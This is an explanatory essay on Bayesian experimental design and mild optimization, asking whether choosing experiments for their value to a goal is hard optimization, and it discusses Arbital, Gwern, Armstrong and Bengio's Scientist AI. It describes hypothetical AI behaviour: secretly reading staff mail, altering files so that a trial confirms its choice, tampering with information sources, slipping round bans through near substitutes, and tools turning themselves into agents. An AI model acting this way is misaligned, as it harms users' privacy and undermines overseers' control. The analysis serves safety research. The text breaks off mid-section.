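# Choosing experiments for their value to a goal, and whether this brings back hard optimization

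## Experiments, the value of information, and mild optimization

Experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies which data to collect. In its Bayesian form, before collecting any data, the experimenter lists the results each candidate experiment could produce, estimates how likely and how useful each result would be, and compares the experiments' average usefulness. Mild optimization, an idea from AI safety research, means getting a good result without searching for the most extreme option. Both subjects are relevant when an AI system that ought to optimize mildly also has to decide what to find out.

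An experiment here is any action that someone takes at least partly for what its result will reveal. In *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) count as experiments both running a detailed simulation to calibrate a simpler one and planning the route of an aircraft that carries instruments. By this definition, asking a colleague a question or opening a file is also an experiment. An experiment's design consists of its adjustable settings, such as where a sensor goes or how long a trial lasts.

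### What a result is worth

Suppose an AI must install one of two office systems, A or B. Before any investigation, each is equally likely to be the one staff need. The payoff is 1 for installing the right system and 0 for the wrong one.

The 50/50 belief is the prior, the probabilities held before the data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with a result to give the posterior. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the result if that possibility is true, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose a short trial points to the right system 90% of the time, and it points to A. The product for A is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the product for B is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the posterior probability of A is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9.

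Probabilities alone do not settle what to do. Loredo points out in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* that a bet on an improbable outcome can make sense if the win is large and the loss small. Decision theory therefore ranks actions by expected utility, which is the sum of the payoffs of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Without the trial, installing either system has an expected utility of 0.5. After the trial, installing the system it favors has an expected utility of 0.9.

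The difference, 0.4, is the trial's value of information: how much an experiment should improve the payoff of the decision that follows it. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, this definition, as a rise in expected utility, goes back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961. Later in the 1960s Ronald Howard used the buying price instead, the most that a decision maker should pay for the information. Within one decision problem the two measures rank sources of information identically when utility is linear in money, and the office example needs only the expected-utility version. Write $\xi$ for the design, $y$ for the result, $\theta$ for the unknown, $a$ for the later action and $U$ for the payoff. Then

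$$\mathrm{VOI}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid\xi)}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid y,\xi)}[U(a,\theta)]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}[U(a,\theta)].$$

The left-hand term is the average payoff from seeing the result and then picking the best action, and the right-hand term is the payoff of the best action chosen without seeing the result.

This quantity is never negative if the experiment is free and the experimenter also makes the later decision. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* contain a short proof. The expected payoff of the action that looks best now equals the average of its expected payoffs after each possible result. After each result, the best available action does at least as well as that fixed action, so choosing after seeing the result gives an average payoff at least as high. The two averages are equal, and the experiment is worth nothing, exactly when no result would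 lead to a better choice.

Both conditions matter. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) shows that more informative data can make the expected outcome worse when somebody else acts on the data by a fixed rule, for example a regulator who applies a set significance test. In the office, the AI system both investigates and installs, so the guarantee holds.

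Two other investigations are open to it. It could read device logs, which would reveal a fact that has eight equally likely values but no bearing on which system staff need. The choice afterwards would still be a coin flip, so the value is 0. Or it could secretly read staff mail, which would settle the matter and raise the payoff from 0.5 to 1, a value of 0.5. This equals the expected value of perfect information, which is the gain from learning the truth. *Value of Information* (2017) explains that this is an upper bound on the gain from any new data.

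### What a result teaches

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure for a different purpose: experiments meant to add to knowledge, with no particular decision in view. It builds on Claude Shannon's entropy, which expresses uncertainty as a number. For probabilities $p_i$ the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$ bits (natural logarithms give nats instead). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely values have 3 bits, and a 90/10 split has 0.469 bits. Expected information gain is the average drop in entropy from prior to posterior:

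$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid\xi)}\Big[H[p(\theta)]-H[p(\theta\mid y,\xi)]\Big].$$

Expected information gain, like the value of information, is never negative. A single result can leave an experimenter less certain than before, but uncertainty does not increase on average over the possible results. Huan and colleagues note that the expected gain is zero only when the result is statistically independent of the unknown.

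In the office, the trial reduces the uncertainty about the right system from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, a gain of 0.531 bits. Reading the mail removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty. Reading the logs yields 3 bits, all about the irrelevant fact.

| Experiment | Information gain about everything unknown | Information gain about which system staff need | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading device logs | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
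| Short trial | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.4 |
| Secretly reading staff mail | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |

If the AI system ranks experiments by how much they reduce its uncertainty about everything, the logs come first and the trial comes last. Ranking them by value of information instead puts the mail first and makes the logs worthless.

Much of the disagreement between information gain and value of information comes from the choice of unknown. Information gain ranks the three experiments in the same order as value of information when it is measured only on the question of which system staff need. Huan and colleagues give a physical example in which a source at an unknown location releases a substance that spreads and drifts across a square region, and the experimenter may place one sensor. The best position for learning where the source is differs markedly from the best position for predicting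 the later concentration at a given spot.

Even with the right unknown chosen, the two scores can disagree. Suppose the office could also run a survey that gives a conclusive answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing usable. The survey yields 0.6 bits about the right system, more than the trial's 0.531, but its value of information is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, less than the trial's 0.4. This happens because the scores weight certainty differently. Going from 50% to 90% confidence adds 0.531 bits and 0.4 of payoff, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.469 bits but only 0.1 of payoff. The survey sometimes provides that last increase in confidence, which adds a lot of information but does little to improve the installation decision.

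Iqbal and Rainforth explain that every decision problem has a matching measure of uncertainty, which is the loss still expected from the best action. For the office installation, that measure is the chance of installing the wrong system. Shannon entropy matches a problem in which the action is to announce a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Expected information gain is therefore also a value of information, but for a forecaster with that loss rather than for someone who has to install software.

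Practitioners run into the same gap. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) criticizes standard methods for treating all uncertainty as equally worth reducing. It instead designs experiments to improve the later decision, with applications that include epidemic management and drug dosing. The paper proves that when the decision depends on only some linear combinations of the unknowns, learning about the remaining directions gives its method no reason to adjust the design. The device logs are an extreme example of such a direction.

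### Taking the maximum

Both quantities serve as a score, the number by which someone ranks experiments. The standard next step is to take the experiment with the highest one. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe maximizing expected information gain as the most common approach in the field, and Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, state the goal in the same form:

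$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\mathrm{EIG}(\xi).$$

When an experiment is meant to inform a decision, the score changes, but the chosen design is still the one that maximizes it. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) defines the optimal design as the one with the largest expected gain in the utility of the best decision, which is the value of information. *Active Inference with People* (2026) matches the score to the study's purpose, using information gain for studies that seek only knowledge and expected utility for those that prefer some outcomes to others, such as clinical trials. In practice, the maximization is often approximate because information gain is hard to compute, but the goal is still the maximum.

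Hard optimization means taking the option with the highest score, however unusual it is. An AI system that optimizes hard for value of information would read the staff's mail if that option scored highest.

The formula goes wrong here because its payoff counts only whether the right system ends up installed. Loredo notes that an experimenter can subtract the costs of an experiment from its utility. The mail beats the trial by only 0.1, so if the designers had subtracted 0.2 for the breach of privacy, the mail's net score would have been 0.3 and the trial would have won. This correction works for any harm that somebody foresees, but the worry is that the score will still leave out unmodelled harms.

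### Why less than the maximum can be better

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they select hard on it. Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose 1,000 options have true values that follow a standard normal distribution, and each option's score is its true value plus an independent error of the same spread. An option can score high because it is good or because its error is large and favorable, and on average half of a high score is error. A random pick from the top-scoring tenth has an average score of about 2.5 and an average true value of about 1.2. The single top scorer has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3, so its score overstates its true value by more.

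In that benign setting, the top-scoring option is still the best choice on average, though its true value tends to be lower than its score. Serious damage requires errors that are rare and large. If the top-scoring option carries an unmodelled harm of 100, the maximizer always takes that option and ends up near −98. A random pick from the top hundred incurs the harm one time in a hundred, which lowers its average value by 1 but still leaves it slightly above zero. These figures come from a toy calculation, and whether the errors in real scores are benign or damaging is an empirical question. But a designer who cannot tell which kind of error a score contains has a reason to accept options with somewhat lower scores.

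*Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the standard illustration. Someone asks a powerful AI system to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a hard optimizer may go on to fill galaxies with pink cars, or at least keep working to raise its car-painting score by tiny amounts.

Low impact, which is easy to confuse with mildness, concerns what a system scores rather than how hard it searches. A low-impact system tries to minimize its footprint on the world, and it may do so as hard as it can. If the measure of that footprint has even a subtle flaw, a search for the lowest possible score is likely to find it. Arbital recommends having both low impact and mildness, on the security principle that each part of a design should be safe on its own and that the rest should remain safe if that part is not.

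Putting a ceiling on the goal's payoff does not produce mild optimization either. Suppose the payoff is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Extra pink cars add nothing to the payoff, but the system is never quite certain that it has succeeded, so it keeps working because a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success outranks one with 0.999. A rule that accepts any plan with an expected payoff of at least 0.95 does better, but, as Arbital observes, it permits mild plans without excluding extreme ones. Similarly, in the office example, a rule that accepts any experiment worth at least 0.35 admits both the trial and the mail.

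### Measuring how hard a rule selects

To say how mild a rule is, we need to compare it with a base distribution, which is a reference distribution over options, such as how often careful people would ordinarily choose each one. Suppose, for illustration, that careful IT staff facing the office problem would run the trial 79% of the time, look through device logs 20% of the time and secretly read mail 1% of the time.

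The selection factor of an option is how many times likelier a choice rule makes it than the base distribution does. With $\pi(x)$ for the rule's probability of choosing option $x$ and $b(x)$ for the base probability, it is

$$s(x)=\frac{\pi(x)}{b(x)}.$$

Optimization pressure is how far a rule shifts probability toward high-scoring options, and selection factors measure it. Copying the careful staff gives every option a factor of 1. Maximizing value of information always selects the mail, which gets a factor of 1/0.01 = 100, while the other two options get 0. Maximizing information gain about everything always selects the logs, which get a factor of 5. One proposed limit on this pressure is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which samples from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of the base distribution and so keeps every selection factor at or below $1/q$.

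The factor shows how much more depends on the score being right about that option. A large factor doesn't necessarily mean harm, since many unusual actions are harmless. But if reading mail does harm of size $h$ that the score leaves out, the careful staff cause $0.01h$ on average and the maximizer causes all of it. The factor also depends heavily on the base distribution. If careful staff would read mail once in 10,000 cases, the factor is 10,000, and if they never would, it has no finite value.

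Arbital warns that a system that looks mild overall can contain maximizing steps, because at many points in its reasoning, taking the top-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random high-ranked one. Choosing an experiment looks like one of those points, since the standard methods for it take a maximum over actions. Is choosing experiments for their relevance to a goal hard optimization, even in a system whose final decisions are mild? If so, does quantilizing or randomizing the choice remove the optimization pressure?

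## The case that choosing useful experiments is hard optimization over actions

Suppose an AI system always runs the experiment with the highest value of information, then takes the best action given the result. It ends up with the same plan it would have found by listing every combination of experiment and follow-up and keeping the best. On this view, an experiment is the first move of an optimized plan, and the optimization is no milder because that move gathers information.

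### One search over two-step plans

A two-step plan consists of an experiment $\xi$ and a follow-up rule $\delta$, which assigns an action to each possible result. In the notation of the value-of-information formula, the plan's expected payoff is

$$V(\xi,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,\xi)}\big[U(\delta(y),\theta)\big].$$

Hold the experiment fixed and look for the best rule. The action after one result places no constraint on the action after another, so the best rule takes the best action after each result separately:

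$$\max_\delta V(\xi,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid\xi)}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid y,\xi)}[U(a,\theta)]\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the first term of the value of information. The second term, the payoff $V_0$ of acting without an experiment, is the same number for every experiment, so subtracting it leaves the ranking alone. Hence

$$V_0+\max_\xi \mathrm{VOI}(\xi)=\max_{\xi,\,\delta} V(\xi,\delta).$$

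The office example is small enough to check by counting the follow-up rules. The trial has two possible results and the AI chooses between two systems, so there are four rules: always install A, always install B, follow the trial, or do the opposite. The logs have eight possible results, so there are 256 rules, but none of them is useful.

| First step | Follow-up rules | Best rule | Expected payoff | Gain over 0.5 |
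|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experiment | 2 | Install either | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reading device logs | 256 | Any | 0.5 | 0 |
| Short trial | 4 | Install what the trial favors | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Secretly reading staff mail | 4 | Install what the mail reveals | 1 | 0.5 |

The best of these 266 plans starts with the mail. The last column is the value of information, which the AI could have computed without writing down any plan.

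Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026), in *Action-BED*, prove a general version for whole sequences of experiments, stated with losses to minimize instead of payoffs to maximize. They credit Dennis Lindley and Philip Dawid with earlier forms for single design decisions. In the method they build on this result, one neural network picks the experiments, a second picks the final action, and gradient descent adjusts both to reduce the same expected loss. Training therefore shapes the first network entirely by how well the second ends up doing. The paper uses this method to avoid an awkward calculation of posteriors and does not discuss AI safety.

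This remains true when the payoff includes the cost of the experiment. *Bayesian Optimal Sample Design for Surveys with Heteroscedasticity* (2026) describes Lindley's 1972 framework, in which the loss may depend on the experiment and its data as well as on the final estimate and the truth. The identity also holds for expected information gain, which is the value of information for a forecaster with a logarithmic loss. Maximizing it is therefore still planning toward the forecaster's goal.

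The identity requires a maximum at both steps. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) studies when a complete plan fixed in advance agrees with choices made one at a time. Its example is a walker who may buy a newspaper for its weather forecast before deciding whether to pack a waterproof. If the walker maximizes expected utility, the two approaches agree. Under other rules of choice they can disagree, and the walker's plan may include a packing decision that the same rule would reject once the forecast is known. The identity therefore doesn't cover an AI system with a mild rule for its final decision, and whether that rule also makes the choice of experiment milder is a separate question.

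### Experiments also change things

In the formula, an experiment reveals $\theta$ without changing it. Rossa and colleagues make this explicit when they require that beliefs about the unknown, before any data, should not depend on how the data will be gathered. Real investigations can also change the world. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) study partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state of its surroundings. Their approach does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. For example, a robot that stops to ask a question arrives later, and one that drives forward may find out by crashing that it was in a dead end.

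The case is stronger when an experiment can change what it is meant to measure. Suppose the office AI is allowed to convert everyone's files to system A's format "as part of the trial". Staff then need A, and the AI can install it for an expected payoff of 1 without having learned anything about what they needed before. A search over plans scores this as highly as reading the mail. In a discussion of AI systems that only answer questions, the essayist Gwern relays a similar worry from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that such a system could make questions about the world easier to answer by simplifying or controlling the world.

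### What happens to a fixed charge

Reading the mail beats the trial by only 0.1, so the earlier privacy charge of 0.2 was enough to put the trial ahead. It is enough only at those stakes. Let the right installation be worth $S$ instead of 1. The mail is then worth $0.5S$, the trial $0.4S$, and the gap between them $0.1S$. A fixed charge $c$ keeps the trial ahead only while

$$c>0.1S,\quad\text{or}\quad S<10c.$$

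With a penalty of $c=0.2$ for the breach, the protection fails once $S$ passes 2. If the software runs a hospital and $S$ is 100, the gap is 10, fifty times the penalty. Each extra percentage point of confidence in the right choice is then worth 1, five times the penalty the designers chose. The intrusion into the mailboxes is the same as before, but the fixed penalty is now compared with a much larger number.

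One repair is to make the penalty proportional to the stakes, say $0.2S$. This works at every scale, but it is an odd account of harm, because it treats the same breach as a hundred times worse when the software matters a hundred times more. It also requires someone to have foreseen the problem with the mail.

Another repair is a flat ban on reading mail. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if a criterion ranks some behavior first and a ban or penalty removes it, the next-best option may be a very similar behavior that the ban or penalty misses. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, this happens because the banned behavior probably had a high value by the system's own measure, and a close copy is likely to have one too. In the office, the copy might be reading staff chat messages. If those identify the right system 97% of the time, reading them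 is worth $0.47S$, which still beats the trial. This follows from the two-step identity, since reading mail ranked first because it leaves little doubt before the installation, and other actions that do the same will also rank high.

### A maximizer in one component

Arbital observes that a maximizing step fits easily into many points of a system's reasoning, so even a mild system might not choose its experiments mildly. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* adds that giving an AI a limited goal does not make the whole AI limited. Designers also have to check whether any subprocess tries to do something "as far as possible". The page's example is a subprocess that improves memory efficiency without limit.

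An experiment chooser is a more worrying candidate than a memory manager for two reasons, which Arbital does not give but which follow from the identity. First, it acts on the world, since running an experiment is an action. Second, the standard component from the statistics literature contains an explicit maximum. An engineer who adds this component to an otherwise mild system has added a planner, even if it is labeled "information gathering".

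Arbital also warns that a system that accepts any good-enough plan may build a maximizer, because that plan is probably good enough. The same problem can arise on a smaller scale with adaptive experiments. A system may use only mild optimization to choose the option "run whatever sequence of tests settles the question fastest", but that choice still starts a process that optimizes every later test.

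### The pressure from competition

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that careful developers will give up a lot if they leave the component out. If they could easily do without it, the concerns above would matter little. The essay argues against Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build "tool" AIs, which calculate the best action and report it for a person to carry out, instead of "agent" AIs, which carry it out themselves.

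Gwern argues partly from speed. If human review takes up half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall pace. More relevant to experiments, Gwern also argues that a system that picks its own data points will learn more from the same number, because some are much more informative than others. Gwern cites results collected by Burr Settles showing that, on a toy problem, choosing which examples to label cuts the number needed for an error rate $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The usual example is finding a hidden threshold on a line. Locating it to within a thousandth of the line's length takes on the order of a thousand randomly placed examples, but only about ten if each query halves the remaining interval.

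Gwern also argues that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so reduce itself to a tool. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Designers who forbid a system to choose its experiments give up some performance that their competitors can keep.

Another remark in Gwern's essay supports this position more than Gwern claims. Human experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their data lacks examples from the regions they avoid. A single sample from a region far from all the others can therefore be unusually informative. If that holds generally, the experiments that careful people rarely run will tend to be among the highest-scoring ones, and a maximizer will come to favor them even when nobody has included anything harmful among the options.

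Gwern's argument makes a good case that choosing beats not choosing, but a weaker case that competition favors taking the maximum. One of his own examples is evidence against the second claim. In queueing, joining the shorter of two randomly picked lines greatly reduces the worst delays compared with joining one at random, but looking at three or more lines adds relatively little. Developers might therefore get most of the benefit from quite gentle selection.

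Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* reaches a related conclusion without relying on competition. If a tool AI is asked for the best plan to achieve a goal with its owner's resources, those resources include the AI itself, which may well be the most capable thing the owner has. So for almost any goal, the best plan is some version of "turn me into an agent with that goal". A plan that has people constantly consult the tool and follow its advice has much the same effect, even if it doesn't explicitly make the tool an agent.

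Applied to experiments, the argument covers a system that only recommends what to test. The best two-step plan may well be "give me direct access and let me run the tests", since each test can then build on the last without waiting for a person. Armstrong calls the argument "somewhat weaker" than a parallel one about satisficers, and the discussion under the post is skeptical. One participant points out that asking for directions to Tunbridge Wells does not get you a route to Timbuktu. Another defends the argument for a toy setup but leaves open how far it generalizes. The doubt seems fair for narrow systems. A program that ranks 64 positions for a sensor has no option to become an agent, and the argument applies only where the range of possible experiments is about as wide as the range of possible actions.

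### Whether well-chosen questions pay

Gwern's evidence comes mostly from older machine learning. Newer experiments test language models directly, and they give the competitive argument solid but qualified support.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, adapted the board game Battleship. A Captain who cannot see the ships on an 8×8 board may ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots, while a Spotter who sees the whole board answers yes or no. They recorded 126 games between people, then had language models play Captain in 54 games per strategy, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. They modeled each answer as wrong 10% of the time, so a question with equally likely answers is worth 0.531 bits, the same as the office trial, which is also right 90% of the time.

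They added three components to the plain models. The first samples up to ten candidate questions from the model and asks the one with the highest expected information gain. The second fires at the square most likely to hold a ship, given all the answers so far. The third uses a simple form of value-of-information reasoning. It looks one step ahead and asks a question only if the best shot afterwards would be more likely to hit than the best shot now, even with the later shot's chance of hitting discounted by 5%.

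Together, the additions raised Meta's small Llama-4-Scout from 0.367 to 0.764 and OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.450 to 0.782 on a 0-to-1 targeting score that balances hits per shot against ship squares found. GPT-5 without the additions scored 0.716. The improved Llama won about 82% of matched comparisons with people, up from 8%, and 67% of those with GPT-5, at roughly 1% of GPT-5's cost.

However, better questions alone improved targeting very little. The first component nearly eliminated questions that could yield no new information (from 18.5% of Llama's questions to 0.2%), but by itself it raised the targeting score by only 0.021 to 0.026, well under a tenth of the full improvement. The weaker models couldn't turn what they learned into good shots. GPT-5 gained little from better questions or better shots, probably because it was already doing something similar internally. The result is therefore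 stronger evidence for systems that connect questions to actions, as the identity describes, than for good questions alone.

Grand and colleagues restricted the Spotter to yes-or-no answers because players with money at stake might otherwise ask for the coordinates of every ship, which is the Battleship equivalent of reading the mail. They were able to rule this out because they controlled the whole game.

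Other researchers now build information gain into training. In reinforcement learning, a language model tries a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices that earned reward. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, which gives little indication of which question or search helped. Several methods from 2026 therefore reward the model for gaining information along the way. As *A²TGPO* (2026) describes it, an earlier method called IGPO rewards each turn by how much it changes the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. *CIGPO* (2026) extends the idea to agents that read evidence over several turns, and *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to favor informative search attempts when the number of attempts is limited.

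Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, varied the weight given to such a reward. Their system samples answers with and without the retrieved documents, groups answers that mean the same thing, and rewards a search for raising the probability of the correct group. They rejected simple entropy reduction because it would also reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was 29.9% when the information reward had no weight, 34.6% at a weight of 0.6, 30.4% at 0.8 and 32.0% at 1.0. Every positive weight beat zero, but accuracy did not change smoothly with weight, so the exact optimum may partly reflect noise.

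Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, trained agents to help users whose requests leave out something important, such as a flight booking with no date. Their reward compares the probability that the model gives to its own next action with and without the user's reply. A question earns reward if the answer changes what the agent does. A gate gives this reward more weight when a batch of attempts all score about the same on the task, and less once the task results begin to separate good attempts from bad. Averaged over 13 measures on three benchmarks, the scores were:

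| Base model | Before training | Best rival training method | Information reward only | Information and task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.267 | 0.410 | 0.312 | 0.455 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.319 | 0.481 |

Training on information alone barely helped one model and slightly hurt the other. Adding the task reward put both ahead of every rival method. A developer who follows these results will train agents to ask questions for the sake of the task, which is planning toward a goal under the position.

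Kong and colleagues also prove that success requires information. To identify which of $M$ equally likely intentions a user has, with a chance of error of at most $\delta$, an agent must collect at least

$$\log M-h(\delta)-\delta\log(M-1)$$

nats of information reward on average, where $h$ is the entropy of a $\delta$ versus $1-\delta$ split. Put in the office's numbers, $M=2$ and $\delta=0.1$, and the bound is 0.368 nats, or 0.531 bits. The trial supplies exactly that. So no system can reach 90% reliability without some investigation at least as informative as the trial. The theorem sets a minimum, though, and an agent that stops on reaching it has satisfied the theorem without maximizing anything.

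This work gives some sign of what harder pressure on an information score does. When Kong and colleagues removed the gate, the agents asked many more vague, open-ended questions and their conversations grew longer. These effects are a nuisance but not dangerous. None of these benchmarks gives the agents anything like a mailbox to read, so they can show that goal-directed questions help, but not that a maximizer would choose a harmful one. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues dispute that choosing useful experiments has to serve a goal of the system's own.

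### The ceiling on what information is worth

No experiment in the office can be worth more than 0.5, the expected value of perfect information, so the optimization pressure might also have a limit. A system has nothing left to find out once it knows the answer, unlike with an ordinary goal, where there can always be more to gain.

If the score subtracts an experiment's costs, the limit ensures that an experiment with listed costs above 0.5 always scores worse than running no experiment. The AI will therefore not hire a thousand consultants to choose office software. But the limit only protects against listed costs. An experiment with an unmodelled harm of 100 can still reach the maximum value of 0.5, because its score omits that harm. The limit also rises with the stakes, to $0.5S$.

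A limit on the gain also doesn't restrict how unusual the winning experiment can be. The mail's selection factor of 100 depends on how rarely careful staff read it, not on the payoff. If anything, the unusual options are likely to be at the limit. People leave some doubts unresolved to respect privacy or avoid risk, and an experiment that removes all doubt often has to ignore those reasons.

The value of experiments can also keep rising forever while staying bounded, as with the pink car. Suppose the office AI can repeat the trial with fresh, independent groups of staff and go with the majority result. One trial is worth 0.4, three are worth 0.472, five 0.491 and seven 0.497. If extra trials have no downside, a maximizer always has a reason to run more.

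Five trials come within 0.009 of the value of reading the mail, so a fixed privacy penalty of 0.2 now keeps the AI out of the mail until $S$ reaches about 23. With a single trial, the penalty failed once $S$ reached 2. The improvement comes from having a harmless substitute that is nearly as good, and it does not depend on a ceiling.

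## The case that experiment choice can be kept apart from goals

The case for calling experiment choice hard optimization assumed that one system scores the experiments, picks one, runs it and acts on the result for a payoff. Designers can split up those jobs so that the system making the forecasts has no payoff, a separate program proposes experiments, and people decide which ones to run. It is then less obvious that anything is planning toward a goal. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have described such a division in detail. Other designs let an AI decide when to explore but leave a human mentor to decide how.

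### The Scientist AI and its experiment generator

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations instead of acting on the world. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their probabilities. In the paper's terms, an agent combines intelligence, goals and affordances (ways of affecting the world). The Scientist AI should have a great deal of intelligence and very little in the way of goals or affordances.

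Their argument that the Scientist AI will not develop goals starts with its training. A system trained by reinforcement learning can earn more reward by changing the world. The Scientist AI trains on a fixed dataset with no outside feedback, so it can improve its training objective only by changing its own parameters. It also keeps no memory between queries, so it has nowhere to store a plan. They expect a preference for short theories to work against hidden agendas, because ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any data is considered, though they say this threat needs more research.

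Science still needs experiments, and there are too many possible ones to list. The paper therefore proposes training a generator to suggest them. Its training data come from three draws:

1. an experiment $\xi$, from an exploratory version of the current generator;
2. a theory $\theta$ relevant to that experiment, from the Scientist AI's posterior;
3. a result $y$, which the Scientist AI samples as if the theory were true and somebody had run the experiment.

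The Scientist AI then computes the probabilities needed for

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid\theta,\xi)}{p(y\mid\xi)},$$

which measures how much more probable the theory made the result. For the office trial, a correct result has probability 0.9 under the true answer and 0.5 overall, which gives 0.848 bits. A misleading result gives log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.322 bits. The average, 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322, is the familiar 0.531 bits. A second neural network learns to predict this quantity from the description of the experiment alone. With a squared-error loss it learns the average, which is the expected information gain.

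That estimate becomes the reward for the generator. Bengio and colleagues would train the generator as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce objects with probability proportional to their reward. Experiments expected to give more information are sampled more often, but the generator does not always produce the highest-scoring one. People then perform or simulate the sampled experiments, add the results to the dataset and start the cycle again.

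Both networks learn from simulated results, so the generator is never rewarded for an experiment's real effects. A guardrail also uses the Scientist AI to estimate the probability that a proposed experiment violates some plausible reading of a safety specification, and rejects the experiment if that probability is too high.

How mild the generator is depends on how steeply an experiment's probability rises with its information gain, which the paper leaves open. The authors mention in another context that changing a GFlowNet's "temperature" can turn it into an approximate optimizer. An engineer who wanted better experiments could make that change without changing anything else in the design.

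### Tampering with the sources of information

Bengio and colleagues warn that a system designing experiments to reduce uncertainty might tamper with its sources of information. They propose excluding such hacking from the experiment's scope and treating the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which it forecasts results. A plan to alter the AI's code then gets no credit, because that code doesn't exist in the hypothetical world.

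This protects the AI's code better than it protects everything else. If the score were exact, some tampering would score poorly even without this protection. For example, an experiment whose instrument is rigged to show a fixed reading has zero expected information gain, because the reading reveals nothing about any theory. But the score comes from a trained network, and a generator trained on that network's output will also favor experiments that the network scores too highly.

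Experiments that change the thing they study are harder to rule out. If the office AI converts everyone's files to system A's format, it becomes certain about what staff will need afterwards. To exclude this, someone has to decide which changes count as hacking and which are a normal part of a trial. A list of forbidden changes can miss some, just as the ban on reading mail left chat messages unprotected.

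### The 2026 versions

More recent work further reduces the system's role in experiments. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the system that Bengio's group is building at LawZero in a white paper, *The Scientist AI*. They state that it neither performs experiments nor seeks understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit all observations equally well, it averages over both instead of looking for an experiment to separate them, and users cannot give it a drive to look for one. In the office, this system would only report a 50% chance for each program, and nobody would gain the 0.4 that a trial is worth unless a person thought of running one.

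The white paper also sets out a training rule called consequence invariance, which forbids any training signal about the downstream effects of a prediction. The rule excludes ordinary reinforcement learning and objectives that optimize anticipated future performance. An experiment generator rewarded for expected information gain seems to break it, since that reward is a forecast of how well informed the system will be. However, Fornasiere and colleagues require this neutrality only of the component that estimates probabilities. A second component, which generates ideas and arguments, may produce self-serving ones because it can do nothing without the estimator's approval. An experiment generator could be part of this second component, although the remark about averaging over rival theories counts against having one at all.

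*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the division. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and anything observed after deployment can be added only to a larger dataset for a later training run. Any agency the system needs goes in the scaffolding, the code around the predictor, where every selection step must follow explicit, audited criteria. A program that ranks experiments would presumably be part of the scaffolding. That would make it easier to inspect, but the paper's guarantees don't cover the safety of agentic scaffolds.

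A third paper, *AI Safety* (2026), also separates forecasting an action's effects from having an incentive to bring them about. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio argued that the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin adds that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice.

People can use a predictor to rank experiments even if it never suggests one. A user can ask how probable each experiment's possible results would be under each theory, use the answers to calculate each experiment's expected information gain, and choose the experiment with the largest, as the standard method does. The predictor has no goal in this arrangement, but the user still maximizes expected information gain.

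### Ten harmful experiments among ten thousand

The proposal relies on its screen, so it matters how the screen and the choice rule work together. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate experiments and the ten with the highest scores are harmful. The screen passes every harmless candidate and has a 1% chance of missing each harmful one, independently of the others.

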